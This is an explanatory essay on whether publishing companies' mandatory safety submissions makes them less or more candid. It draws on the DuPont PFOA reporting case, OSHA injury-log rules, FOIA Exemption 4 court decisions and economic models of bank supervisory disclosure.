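# Whether public disclosure chills candor in mandatory safety submissions

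## What are the two claims, and what would count as candor?

Governments require many companies to supply evidence about the safety of what they make or do. Drug makers file trial results, chemical companies report hazards, employers log injuries, banks show examiners their records, and since January 2026 developers of the most capable AI models have had to report serious incidents to California. Only some of this evidence becomes public, and people who write and study such rules disagree about how publication affects it. The chill claim is that companies that expect outside readers submit less, write more vaguely or leave the drafting to lawyers. The discipline claim is that outside readers make submissions more accurate and complete. Both claims are about candor, meaning how complete, specific, accurate and prompt a submission is, especially about facts that hurt the company.

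In 1981 DuPont found a synthetic chemical, PFOA, in the blood of pregnant workers at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia, where it made Teflon products. At least one woman had passed the chemical to her fetus. US law requires a chemical company to inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately when it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a substance poses a substantial risk. EPA has made these substantial-risk notices public for decades, so DuPont had reason to expect that outsiders would read any notice it filed, and it did not file one. When EPA took action against the company, it recounted that it had received the results only in 2001, from a lawyer suing on behalf of residents of West Virginia and Ohio (EPA 2004).

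EPA's account does not establish why DuPont kept quiet. Fear of public alarm would explain its silence, but so would several other fears that have little to do with publication.

### The two claims at full strength

*Comments of the Motor & Equipment Manufacturers Association* (MEMA, 2022) states the chill claim clearly. The association, which represents American makers of vehicle parts, objected to a plan by the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to publish employers' injury records case by case. Employers must decide whether each injury is work-related, which is often unclear. MEMA wrote that with most Covid infections, no employer could tell where the worker had caught the disease. Because recording an injury admits no fault, employers have tended to record the doubtful cases. Once a record is public under the company's name, plaintiffs' lawyers, unions and competitors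 can use it as leverage. MEMA therefore argued that publication would create "a perverse incentive for employers to be more restrictive" in what they record.

The argument is strong because it doesn't assume that employers lie. Even if an employer could defend every omission, the regulator would still lose the borderline cases, where a new hazard may well show up first. Timing can make the problem worse. When OSHA proposed to collect and post records every quarter, the Allied Universal Corporation predicted that employers would leave out close cases because they might never be able to remove an entry once it was published. OSHA (2016) chose annual collection instead, but it cited burden and data quality as its reasons and did not concede that employers would leave out close cases.

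In *Seeking Truth for Power*, Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004) argue that regulators learn most from sources willing to answer follow-up questions and fill in background. Because formal demands seldom produce this cooperation, they favor keeping "some degree of opacity" in regulation. US bank supervisors defend the secrecy of their examinations on similar grounds.

MEMA wanted OSHA to withdraw the rule, and it offered a prediction rather than an observation. OSHA (2023) answered the related concern about companies' reputations by noting that it had published annual injury summaries since 2009 and that no commenter had given a specific example of harm. This is a fair reply about reputation, but it only partly answers the chill claim, which requires that the people filling in the log expect harm, whether or not it follows.

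The discipline claim is older. Kwoka and Dupey, in *Targeted Transparency as Regulation*, trace it to Louis Brandeis, the future Supreme Court justice, whose much-quoted line about sunlight as a disinfectant concerned investment bankers. Brandeis thought bankers would charge less if they had to publicize their fees. Kwoka and Dupey write that this kind of disclosure works through shame and through the reactions of customers and investors.

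Both routes lead to better conduct, but that doesn't establish that they lead to better evidence. OSHA's 2016 rule gave a reason to expect better evidence too. A company executive must certify that the annual injury summary is correct, and a minority of employers were careless about this. Certification failures made up as much as a tenth of all record-keeping violations. OSHA believed that these employers would take more care if they knew that the agency would receive their data and the public might examine it. The argument can be taken further than OSHA took it. A false statement that one overworked official might miss is much riskier when thousands of people can read it, including workers who know who got hurt and rival scientists who can rerun the analysis. Still, OSHA was stating a belief, and it did not separate the effect of submitting data to the agency from the effect of exposing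 it to the public.

OSHA's original rationale was that publication would "nudge" employers to prevent injuries "so they are not seen as unsafe places to work," a passage that CWS, a coalition of business groups, later quoted against the agency. An employer can avoid being seen as unsafe by repairing the machine or by leaving the injury out of the log. This is awkward for both sides because the same motive underlies both claims. Both can also be true of one company, which might check its figures more carefully and write its narratives more vaguely. Kwoka and Dupey report that research on disclosure laws has found mixed, if not outright negative, results. But those studies mainly examine whether disclosure changes behavior at a reasonable cost, and a law's success or failure on that measure doesn't show whether the disclosures were frank.

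### What compulsion leaves to the company

In practice, a legal duty to submit safety information leaves a company a good deal of choice. The obvious objection to the chill claim is that the company has no choice. Courts have given that objection some weight when judging qualitative impairment, the legal argument that releasing compelled information will lower the quality of what an agency receives later.

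A company first decides what to investigate, and a duty to report its findings does not cover studies it never ran. Coglianese and colleagues observe that a firm may have reason to stay ignorant if knowledge would bring pressure for costly changes.

The company also makes the first decision about whether a result crosses the reporting threshold. EPA's *Reporting Requirements* define a substantial risk as one of "considerable concern", which two honest toxicologists could apply differently. DuPont maintained that it had already given EPA similar findings from laboratory animals and that the 1981 blood data were "merely confirmatory". In its memorandum on the settlement of the case, EPA (2013) called the same data highly significant because the agency had no other human evidence of the chemical passing from mother to fetus. Because DuPont had made the first decision alone, twenty years passed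 before anyone could dispute it. The official guidance has not helped much lately. EPA acknowledges that it has not updated the guidance in more than 20 years, and it planned to release a new draft for comment in 2026. AI law leaves similar room for judgment. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the definition of catastrophic risk in California's statute excludes certain harms to which a model did not "materially contribute", and somebody has to decide what counts as material.

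Candor also depends on how much a firm says. In 1997 EPA asked DuPont, under a hazardous-waste permit, for "known toxicological information" about PFOA. DuPont sent some but left out the blood data. Usually the gap is less blatant. Coglianese and colleagues point out that an agency must know what to ask for, and that firms that hand over exactly what it requested rarely add anything. A report's format can also leave gaps. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments? (2026)* warns that if developers describe their in-house use of AI only in the documents that accompany a new model, uses unconnected with any release may go unreported.

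Finally, candor may depend on who drafts the submission. Under EPA's rules, a company that sets up internal reporting procedures concentrates the duty to report in the officers who manage them, and those officers carry personal civil and criminal liability. Without such procedures, every employee and officer keeps an individual duty. Even if submissions were never published, a sensible company would route alarming results through a small group of people with a great deal to lose, who could easily bring in the legal department.

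### Measuring candor

No one can observe candor directly. Researchers have to work from traces of it, and each of the usual ones has a weakness.

| Measure | What to look at | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reports | Notices, incidents or log entries per year | Rises and falls with the number of real problems |
| Timeliness | Days between the company's learning a fact and reporting it | The date of learning often comes out only in litigation |
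| Specificity | Named substances, doses, dates and causes, as against boilerplate (standard wording that would fit any company) | Detail can be padding |
| Accuracy | Agreement with a source that the company does not control | Such sources are scarce |
| Unfavourable findings | Share of reported results that hurt the company | A safe product yields few |
| Prior investigation | Tests run and records kept before any report fell due | Outsiders seldom see it |

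The DuPont case shows how much a judgment of candor can depend on whether it is based on timeliness or volume. DuPont's record on timeliness is dismal. The company had the blood data on June 15, 1981, but EPA did not receive them until March 6, 2001, which was 7,204 days later by the agency's count. DuPont looks generous if judged by volume, since it delivered forty-one boxes of documents in December 2004 and January 2005, while the two sides were negotiating. EPA already had most of the contents, but among the rest it found three rat studies that it should have received years before.

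Prior investigation is the most uncomfortable part of the case, because DuPont had looked hard. It sampled drinking water in homes and businesses near the plant, and by 1987 it understood that the water in nearby homes exceeded its own exposure guideline. A company that had never taken a sample would have had nothing to report, broken no reporting rule and left no incriminating file for a lawyer to find. Any study of publication that counts only filed reports will miss companies that have nothing to report because they never looked.

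### Who reads the report

"Publication" covers more than one arrangement, and the differences matter for what a company writes.

Sometimes the company publishes the evidence itself. California's AI law requires this of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. According to the California Legislature's summary, every frontier developer must post a transparency report before deploying a new model, and large frontier developers must also post their safety frameworks on their own websites. The company is then writing the same text for its regulator, its customers and its opponents.

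Elsewhere the regulator receives the evidence and releases it. OSHA's injury data and EPA's substantial-risk notices work this way. An official can redact names or trade secrets before release. The regulator can also release the evidence late or not at all. EPA stopped posting the notices in 2019 because it lacked resources, and EPA (2022) announced that it had resumed in January 2022.

Alternatively, the regulator can receive the evidence and keep it secret. California's law also does this. Reports of critical safety incidents, the serious AI events defined in the statute, go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public-records act. One company may therefore owe both a public document and a confidential one under the same statute, and anyone with access to both could compare them.

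Some proposals change both who writes the report and who reads it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators working inside AI companies write detailed public reports, with the company having only a narrow right to redact sensitive passages.

A company's candor probably depends more on who it expects to read a submission than on the formal disclosure rule. OSHA decided in 2016 to collect and publish case-level injury records from large workplaces, rescinded the requirement in 2019 and brought back a version of it in 2023. Meanwhile, courts rejected the agency's arguments for withholding the annual summaries. An employer filling in an injury log in 2018 could therefore only guess who would eventually read it.

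### Other reasons for a thin report

Fear of lawsuits is the cause of guarded writing that is easiest to mistake for fear of publication. The lawyer who exposed DuPont's blood data obtained the documents through litigation, and a promise of secrecy from EPA would not have prevented that. Publication can make lawsuits more likely by alerting people to claims they could bring. But a company that writes guardedly because a court may order it to produce its files will do so even if the regulator keeps its submissions confidential.

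Fines, by contrast, encourage companies to report. EPA put the theoretical maximum penalty for the unreported blood data at $183,837,500, though a judge who took a milder view of the harm to EPA's work could have cut that to about $6.1 million. Penalties that large can change what a company files even if public access to the filings stays the same. In July 2006, after the settlement, DuPont sent EPA 109 inhalation studies at once, and it had made 176 submissions within about a year, according to an EPA enforcement record, *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company*. EPA released such notices both before and after the settlement, so the more likely explanation for the surge is that failing to report had become expensive.

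Companies also have a separate worry, that disclosure will help their competitors. DuPont claimed the identities of the chemicals in the three rat studies as confidential business information, and several employers' groups told OSHA that figures for hours worked would reveal production volumes. A company that withholds such details may be protecting a trade secret rather than hiding a hazard, but the reader can't tell which from the omission. Even when files are officially confidential, a company that expects them to leak from the regulator will write as if for publication.

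Companies also have reason to fear how the regulator itself will use their submissions. Coglianese and colleagues argue that the more an agency learns about an industry, the better it can justify stricter rules, and confidentiality doesn't prevent this. MEMA objected both to OSHA posting the records and to OSHA using them to choose enforcement targets. If employers had then recorded fewer injuries, nobody could have told whether the publicity or the targeting had caused it.

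Even if publication changed and nothing else changed alongside it, the counts would be hard to interpret. The number of reports depends on how many problems occur, what share of them the company finds, and what share of those it reports. Suppose a factory has 100 injuries a year, learns of 80 percent of them, and records 75 percent of those, so its log lists 60. After publication begins, the log lists 48. The factory may have become safer, with 80 injuries and the same rates of finding and recording them, or it may still have 100 injuries but now record only 60 percent of the ones it learns of. A rise is just as hard to interpret, because it could reflect franker recording, a better search, or more injuries. OSHA warns alongside its own published data that it would be a mistake to call the workplaces with the highest rates the "most dangerous".

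Only a measure from outside the company can distinguish between these possibilities. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, Marchi and Hamilton (2006) used one for air pollution, comparing the emissions that plants reported to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of chemical emissions, with concentrations measured by EPA's own monitors. Large drops in reported emissions were not always matched by similar drops in measured concentrations, so some of the reported reductions may not have happened. The comparison doesn't show whether companies lied or estimated badly. Because the register was public, it also doesn't show whether they would have reported more accurately to a regulator in confidence.

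## Does a legal duty to submit settle the matter?

American judges have argued about the chill claim since the 1970s, mostly in disputes over the word "confidential" in the Freedom of Information Act of 1966 (FOIA). The act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, including those filed by companies. The agency must release them unless it can show that one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, and also commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from someone outside the government and that is "privileged or confidential". Congress did not define "confidential". From 1974 to 2019, the leading test was based on the harm that release would do, which could include making it harder for the government to get the information it needed.

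Public disclosure seems unlikely to chill candor when a company is legally required to file. Courts first took this view and later qualified it, though they almost never saw evidence that publication had made a submission worse.

### Compelled accounts and a compelled form

The test came from *National Parks and Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), a decision of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. A conservation group wanted the audits and annual financial statements of companies that ran concessions in national parks. The trial judge had let the government withhold them because companies don't normally publish them. The appeals court held that this reason was insufficient, and that information was confidential only if its release was likely to impair the government's ability to obtain necessary information in future or to substantially harm the supplier's competitive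 position.

The court took the first concern from the debates in Congress, where Senator Humphrey had warned that publicity would endanger the Bureau of Labor Statistics' sources. The park companies, by contrast, had to hand over their accounts in order to operate. The court therefore saw "presumably no danger" that release would cut off the supply, and it sent the case back only on the question of competitive harm. That presumption is reasonable for accounts that government auditors can check, but weaker for a document whose author decides what is relevant.

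The *Washington Post* soon brought a case about such a document. The National Cancer Institute, which gave out about $1 billion a year, relied on outside scientists to judge grant applications. Each scientist had to file a form listing any organization in which they or their close family had a financial interest related "directly or indirectly" to the work. The newspaper asked for the forms in 1980. In *Washington Post Company v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (1982), the government's only evidence was an affidavit from a personnel director, whose "professional opinion" was that release would make it harder to obtain candid and accurate information. The D.C. Circuit returned the case for fact-finding on whether release would have that effect.

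A later opinion in the same dispute, *Washington Post Company v. US Department of Health and Human Services* (1989), explains how answers on a compulsory form might become less complete. The instruction left room for interpretation, so scientists could read it narrowly and leave out some of their conflicts of interest. Decades later, the vehicle-parts makers' association made much the same argument about injury logs.

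The 1982 record also included rare data from a questionnaire that the plaintiffs in an earlier lawsuit had sent to scientific advisers. The plaintiffs asked whether the advisers would object to serving if a complete list of their affiliations and holdings became public. Only 7 of the 69 who replied said they would. The D.C. Circuit used this result to decide a separate question about privacy, but it also undercuts the government's prediction that publicity would drive many scientists away. It is weaker evidence about candor, because a scientist who was happy to serve might still give less detail on a public form, and the questionnaire did not cover that.

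When the case returned to the trial court, officials supplied more affidavits. The judge called the feared result "speculative" but found the government's arguments sufficient. The newspaper had filed affidavits too, and in January 1989 the appeals court sent the case back for a third time. According to the Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions* (1989), the court held that even a prediction needs some kind of evidentiary proceeding when the other side contests it, and told the trial judge to weigh the likely impairment roughly against the public interest in release. After nearly a decade of dispute, the court still had no finding on whether the scientists would report less.

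### The nuclear operators' reports

The most thorough attempt to establish whether confidentiality protects candor concerned nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the utilities formed the Institute for Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which had about 400 engineers and other staff. When something went wrong at a plant, INPO's analysts asked working-level employees what had happened and why, then wrote reports on causes and remedies. INPO began giving these reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1982, on the understanding that the agency would not share them.

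The plants' operators also had to report certain safety-related events to the NRC within 30 days of discovering them. The D.C. Circuit's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1991) found that these mandatory reports contained essentially the same objective data as INPO's. INPO's reports added candid analysis, much of it from people who had not written the official account. The NRC thus got the facts through a legal duty but relied on a voluntary arrangement for the explanations it prized.

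The Critical Mass Energy Project requested the INPO reports in 1984, and the NRC refused. In 1986 a trial judge sided with the agency, accepting that release would make it harder for the NRC to get such information. An appeals panel set that ruling aside in 1987. INPO had threatened only to stop sending the reports, not to stop writing them, and the NRC conceded that it had the legal power to obtain them anyway. The only remaining question about the supply of information was whether disclosure would make the reports worse.

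The trial judge declined to answer this question. In the 1990 ruling, which the 1991 panel quotes, the judge wrote that "neither more declarations nor a parade of witnesses" could settle the matter in advance. The judge instead ruled for the NRC on the ground that having to compel INPO to submit information would turn the two from collaborators into wary allies and make regulation less efficient.

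The 1991 panel found no evidence that such a dispute would significantly impair the agency's work. The NRC could get the reports by requiring the plants to file them, and INPO had strong reasons to stay on good terms with its members' regulator. The panel also noted that, under the trial judge's argument, any company could make its papers confidential by threatening a dispute.

The panel agreed that the NRC could withhold the reports if limited circulation were necessary to preserve their quality, but it found no proof that it was. INPO already sent the reports to every domestic nuclear utility, some foreign ones, suppliers and contractors. Employees talked even though their employers and the federal regulator would review their comments. The reports did not name them, although an INPO executive testified that an informed reader might sometimes work out who they were. The NRC and INPO replied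 that people in the industry would understand an engineer's speculation, but outsiders might take it out of context and embarrass colleagues.

That reply is plausible, but no plant worker had testified to it, and the record did not show whether the workers knew that the reports were confidential. The only evidence on the point was affidavits from NRC and INPO officials, which the panel dismissed as "self-interested speculations". The panel sent the case back without concluding that release would be harmless, and listed what would help: details of how widely the reports circulated, testimony from the interviewed employees about whether limited circulation mattered to them, and evidence that they knew of it and relied on it. Even this evidence would have shown what employees said they would do, rather than what happened to the reports.

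Nobody ever gathered it. Two of the three panel judges had written separately that they would scrap the harm test if they were free to, and the government asked the full court to rehear the case. According to the Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992), the full court threw out the panel's decision and, by seven votes to four, set different tests under Exemption 4 for voluntary and required submissions. An agency could withhold information that a company gave voluntarily if the company did not customarily release it to the public. The *National Parks* test would apply only to information that a company had to supply. Because INPO had volunteered its reports, they stayed secret, and the court did not have to decide whether publicity would have made them less candid.

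For compulsory submissions, the court's reasoning matters more than the result. The full court said that the government's interest in volunteered information is its continued availability, while its interest in compelled information is its "continued reliability". The judges therefore accepted in principle that disclosure could make a document less reliable even if the company had no right to withhold it. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 Under Critical Mass* (1993) called this qualitative impairment and told agencies to consider it when they feared that disclosure would lower the quality of required submissions. Its example was the 1982 *Washington Post* decision, in which the court accepted that the forms could become less accurate but left the trial judge to decide whether they would. The department expected agencies to rely on competitive harm far more often than on impairment.

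The same guidance treated a submission as voluntary if the agency could have required it but had not. A regulator that wanted to keep a company's safety analysis secret therefore had an odd incentive to request it rather than require it.

### When the companies make the prediction

In most of these disputes an agency predicts how companies will behave, but in the D.C. Circuit's *United Technologies Corp. v. United States Department of Defense* (2010), the companies made the prediction themselves. Sikorsky, which makes helicopters, and Pratt & Whitney, which makes aircraft engines, sued to stop the Defense Contract Management Agency from releasing documents in which it criticized their quality control. Reporters in Connecticut had requested the documents in 2004.

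The agency's regional director at first refused to release the Sikorsky papers, arguing that contractors would supply lower-quality information in future. On appeal within the agency, another official reviewed the same papers and concluded that release would do no such harm. The court mentions no data behind either prediction.

Pratt & Whitney argued that release would probably leave the agency with information of lower "quality, reliability, and detail". A company knows better than anyone how it would behave, but its prediction is hard to weigh because it gains if the judge believes it. The agency answered that the question was for it alone to decide. The D.C. Circuit did not decide whether a company could raise the government's interest when the government was content to publish, though it noted earlier rulings that doubted this. It held that Exemption 4 does not protect companies from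 embarrassment or damage to their reputations, but it sent the case back because the agency had not explained why competitors couldn't use the technical details.

The case would have been a poor test of candor anyway. The agency had classed Pratt & Whitney's written replies to the audit as voluntary and had already decided to withhold them, so the company's own account of what had gone wrong was never at risk of publication.

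### What changed in 2019

In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a newspaper had requested data on how much individual grocery stores took in from food stamps. The Supreme Court used the case to discard the *National Parks* test. SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) records a 6–3 vote and a new rule that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The majority relied on what "confidential" meant in 1966, when dictionaries defined the word without reference to competitive harm. Fenster's *Court gives broad meaning to "confidential" in FOIA exemption* reports the dissenters' objection that dropping harm from the test ran against FOIA's purpose of broad disclosure.

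The ruling removed much of the reason for arguing about qualitative impairment. A federal trial court in Washington soon concluded that the customary-treatment test from *Critical Mass* now covered both compelled and volunteered information. An agency can therefore claim Exemption 4 for a compulsory safety report without proving that publication would make the next one worse. The Department of Justice's current guide, whose chapter on Exemption 4 dates from January 2025, says that companies should back their claims with sworn, specific facts about whether they restrict access to the document, stamp it confidential or make readers sign agreements. Those facts do not show how frankly a company wrote its report.

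The Supreme Court left open whether a claim of confidentiality always requires that the government promised privacy. Since then, several judges have rejected such claims where an agency had said beforehand that it would not keep the information private. In a 2020 case against the Department of Labor, a federal judge in California treated the department's stated intention to post the data online as decisive. So a regulator that wants to publish safety submissions can strengthen its position by saying so before companies file them. The regulator itself will then have to judge the risk to candor when it writes the rule.

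The old argument has partly returned through a 2016 change to FOIA, which also requires an agency to foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects before withholding information. Courts disagree about what that means for Exemption 4. According to the Department of Justice, the federal appeals court in New York looks for commercial or financial harm to the company. A trial court in California has held that loss of privacy is enough. Trial judges in Washington have asked agencies to explain how release would hurt the company and so dissuade others from submitting similar information. One of them, in *Wilson v. FCC* (2022), called the agency's "fear of reduced company candidness" reasonable but still refused to rule for the agency because its showing was too vague.

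Some disputes now depend on whether the information is "commercial", another requirement of the exemption. In the Ninth Circuit's *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025), the department had withheld 16,755 mandatory reports on the make-up of federal contractors' workforces after 4,141 contractors objected to their release. The court ordered the department to release the reports because headcounts by job category, sex and race were not commercial information, and it did not decide whether they were confidential. Companies that file evidence about their products' safety probably cannot lose on that ground, since the court listed records of products' health and safety experience among its examples of commercial information.

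### Why the courts never found out

Judges relied almost entirely on affidavits and predictions, partly because a court has to rule before the agency releases anything. The trial judge in *Critical Mass* was right that witnesses could not settle in advance whether disclosure would make submissions less candid. If a court allows secrecy, there is no disclosure whose effects can be checked. If it orders release, the lawsuit ends, and the law does not require anyone to check whether later submissions got worse.

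The burden of proof also limits what we can infer from the agencies' defeats. An agency that fails to prove impairment loses, even if the impairment is real. The 1991 panel's ruling therefore casts more doubt on the NRC's evidence than on the claim that disclosure chills candor.

The officials' affidavits were guesses, and there is another reason to discount them. Notice & Comment's *Oh SNAP!*, a commentary written before the Supreme Court's ruling, points out that what companies file is critical to judging how diligently the government regulates those companies. An official who swears that publicity would make companies less frank may believe it, but secrecy also shields the official's own agency from criticism.

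Legislatures can avoid the argument by passing a law that keeps the records confidential, as Congress did for bank examinations with a separate FOIA exemption and California did for reports of critical AI safety incidents.

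## What does economic theory predict when a report has two readers?

Economists have tried to deduce whether public disclosure chills candor, which the courts could not establish from affidavits. They model what a company gains and loses by telling the truth to a regulator alone, then add the public as a second reader and work out what a self-interested company would do. Most of this work concerns banks, whose examiners keep their findings secret, and drug companies, which run the trials of their own products. Depending on the assumptions, the models can support either the chill claim or the discipline claim.

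### The price of telling a supervisor bad news

US supervisors examine most banks at least once a year and rate them from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on such things as capital, management and loan quality. They rely partly on what the banks tell them. Investors would like to see the results, but Prescott (2008) argues in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?* that publishing them makes the information harder to collect, even though sharing it seems to add no expense once the government has paid for an examination.

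Prescott and Slivinski (2009), in *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure*, explain why a troubled bank may be less candid when its supervisor publishes what it reports. A bank that gives its supervisor bad news has to deal with the supervisor's response and, if the supervisor publishes the news, with the market's reaction too. A healthy bank has little to fear from either, but a troubled bank has a lot to fear from the market and will withhold information if it expects a bad enough reaction. The supervisor then loses information about the banks it most needs to understand, unless it spends more on gathering that information itself.

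The argument does not apply to every examination. In 2009 supervisors tested whether the 19 largest banks could survive a severe economic shock and published the results. Prescott and Slivinski approve of publishing them, because the test was supposed to reassure investors and secret results could not do that.

They also concede that supervisors have motives of their own, and that publication may force a supervisor to act early on a failing bank. *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2013) develops this point, arguing that published results would let outsiders judge the supervisor's methods even if they told investors nothing new about the banks. The case for secrecy is still in dispute. *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) argues for publishing parts of the ratings, partly because outsiders can hardly tell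 whether examinations are timely and robust.

### Why optional publication unravels

Prescott concluded that letting each bank decide whether to publish its own rating would have the same effect as requiring publication.

Suppose there are five banks, one at each rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and investors assume that any bank that doesn't publish its rating is a 3, the average. The banks rated 1 and 2 publish, since they are better than investors assume. That leaves only the banks rated 3, 4 and 5 silent, so investors assume a silent bank is a 4. The bank rated 3 then publishes, which moves the average to 4.5, so the bank rated 4 publishes too. Investors can now infer that the only silent bank is a 5. Economists call this process unraveling. It explains why US law forbids banks, not just supervisors, from releasing the ratings. If a regulator promised confidentiality but let companies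 publish their good reports, the promise would do little to protect the weaker companies.

Unraveling requires that nobody can fake a report, as Prescott and Slivinski acknowledge. It also requires outsiders to know that a report exists. Everyone knows that a bank has been examined, but nobody outside DuPont knew in 1981 that the company had tested its workers' blood, so its silence revealed nothing. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, model this uncertainty using a company that tests its own product. Buyers who see no result can't tell whether the company is hiding a bad one, ran an inconclusive test or never ran a test. They become somewhat suspicious, but not enough to make the company disclose the result. Many safety submissions are closer to this case than to the bank examination, because the company decides what to investigate.

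### Frankness bought with leniency

In Prescott's model, both a secret examination and the supervisor's response to it stay secret. Berlin (2015), in *Disclosure of Stress Test Results*, dropped the assumption that the response is secret. Supervisors often respond to bad news by making a bank raise capital or limit its dividends, and investors can see both. If a weak bank admits its problems, these measures will reveal them to investors even if the examiner says nothing.

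In Berlin's paper, a bank knows whether it is strong or weak. A strong bank manages its business carefully whether or not it raises more capital, which is expensive. A weak bank does so only if it raises more. The regulator can pay to examine the bank, but the regulator's model reveals whether the bank is strong or weak only with probability *m*. If the regulator catches a weak bank posing as a strong one, it can at most require the capital that the bank should have had all along.

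If admitting weakness always led to a capital requirement, a weak bank would do better to lie, because it would be no worse off if caught and might get away with it. To obtain the truth, the regulator has to excuse some of the banks that admit they are weak. Berlin calculates that if banks that claim to be strong may operate without extra capital unless they are caught lying, the regulator must excuse a bank that admits weakness with probability 1 − *m*, where *m* is the probability that the regulator's model works. It would excuse one in ten of these banks if its model works 90 percent of the time, and four in ten if it works 60 percent of the time. The excused banks then operate with too little capital. Investors can't distinguish them from strong banks, so they charge both kinds more for funding.

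If the regulator publishes everything it learns, weak banks don't confess at all. The regulator has to examine every bank, and when an examination reveals nothing it demands capital from strong and weak alike. Berlin's comparison comes down to an inequality. Publication is better if

(1 − *m*) × *G* ≥ *w* × *c*

Here *w* is the probability that a bank is weak and *c* is the cost of an examination, so the right-hand side is what secrecy saves because banks that admit they are weak need not be examined. *G*, which applies when the regulator's model fails, is the benefit of making weak banks careful minus the cost of the capital that every bank must then hold. The left-hand side is larger when the model is less accurate, so publication is better than secrecy when the model is poor.

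A regulator that knows little must offer the most leniency to get frank reports, even though it seems to need them most. Berlin finds that when a regulator's information falls below a certain level of accuracy, it would do better to stop seeking confessions and demand capital from every bank, even if it keeps everything secret.

### Two assumptions that do most of the work

Berlin calls the limit on punishment essential. With very large penalties, a regulator could get the truth without offering leniency, so secrecy would always be best. Berlin defends the limit as realistic, because a regulator that cares about the economy would hesitate to inflict hugely wasteful penalties for a misleading statement. That defense is persuasive for a bank but less so for a chemical company facing a maximum penalty as large as DuPont's. Large enough penalties could also make companies tell the truth even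 when their reports are published, a possibility Berlin's model leaves out.

The other assumption is that investors can't check the bank. In Berlin's model, depositors see only how much capital the bank raises and what the regulator announces, and they set their price accordingly. Investors in Prescott and Slivinski's account also only react. The discipline claim depends on outsiders who can contradict a report. Neither model includes any, so neither can count against that claim.

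Adding readers does not always lead to more checking. Goldstein and Sapra warn that once regulators publish test results, traders may have less reason to gather their own information, and supervisors then learn less from market prices.

### A worked example with fines and outside readers

In this hypothetical example, a company has discovered a hazard. Reporting it costs the company 10 if only the regulator learns of it and 50 if the public does. If the company conceals the hazard, someone finds out with probability *p*, and the company then bears the same cost plus a fine, *F*.

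Write *C* for the cost of reporting. Honesty costs *C* for certain, and concealment costs *p* × (*C* + *F*) on average. The company reports if honesty is no more expensive, which means that the fine must be at least

*F* = *C* × (1 − *p*) / *p*

| Arrangement | Cost of reporting | Chance that someone finds a concealed hazard | Smallest fine that makes the company report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret reports | 10 | 0.25 | 30 |
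| Published reports, same detection | 50 | 0.25 | 150 |
| Published reports, better detection | 50 | 0.625 | 30 |

The chill claim is that publication raises *C*, the cost of bad news, and the discipline claim is that it raises *p*, the chance of discovery. If publication raises only *C*, the fine has to rise fivefold to keep reports candid. If outside readers also raise *p* from 25 to 62.5 percent, the old fine of 30 is enough. A legislature that orders publication without raising the fine is assuming that outside readers will raise *p* by at least that much.

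Dahm and colleagues derive a fine of the same form in their 2018 paper, with the profit from concealment in place of *C*. They also consider an effect that the table omits. When buyers know that an agency is looking hard for problems, they think better of a company about which it has found nothing, so concealment is more profitable while it lasts. In one of their examples, the formula implies that raising detection from 50 to 80 percent increases the necessary fine by about 16 percent. The fine rises only if profits respond strongly to buyers' confidence, but this possibility means that better detection does not always make up for a small fine. In the constructed example, if better detection raised the public cost of bad news from 50 to 70, the fine would have to be 42 rather than 30.

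The example also assumes that under secrecy a concealed hazard stays out of the newspapers even after someone finds it. Often it would not, as the DuPont case showed. Suppose that a confidential report still costs the company 10, but that discovery of a concealed hazard always becomes public and costs it 50. With a 25 percent chance of discovery, concealment costs 12.5 on average before any fine, so the company reports even if the fine is zero. Secrecy encourages reporting most in this situation, because the company can privately disclose a hazard that might otherwise become public. This advantage is much smaller if the company expects a court to order the release of its confidential report.

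### Why vagueness escapes the fine

So far the company has either reported the hazard or hidden it. A real company can also report it vaguely, by writing that blood tests produced some findings of uncertain significance and leaving out the figures. To fine the company, the regulator would have to prove that it knew the findings were serious, but an honest toxicologist might also have called them uncertain.

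In the constructed example, suppose that a vague report provokes no reaction and that the chance of anyone proving it misleading is 5 percent. To deter vagueness, the fine would have to be 190 under secrecy and 950 under publication. Extra readers don't help much, because they can check a reported concentration against their own measurements but have no way to check the word "uncertain". A fine of 950 would also frighten companies that really were uncertain, and they would probably add boilerplate warnings to everything to protect themselves. Publication may therefore lead a company to report its measurements more accurately and its judgments more vaguely.

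Zhao (2023), in *Regulatory Model Secrecy and Bank Reporting Discretion*, models this kind of blurring. A bank reports on the quality of an asset, and the regulator passes the asset if the report exceeds a threshold. The bank can write its report so that a bad asset looks more like a good one, and how hard this is depends on how much discretion the reporting rules allow. Zhao finds that even the best threshold lets bad assets through too often. Zhao studies whether regulators should reveal their own test models, not whether they should publish what banks tell them. Still, the model suggests that a regulator can reduce reporting discretion when fines don't work.

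Economists call a judgment that nobody can verify cheap talk, because anyone can make it freely and it proves nothing by itself. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, ask when such talk can be honest. The speaker may gain or lose by telling each audience the truth. In public, both audiences hear the same statement, so the speaker is honest only if the gains and losses sum to at least zero. Suppose a company gains 3 by giving its regulator a frank opinion about a hazard, because the regulator responds with helpful advice, but loses 5 if the public hears the same opinion. The company will be frank with the regulator in private but not in public, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. If the public loss is only 2, the company will be frank in both settings, and the regulator's presence makes its public statements believable.

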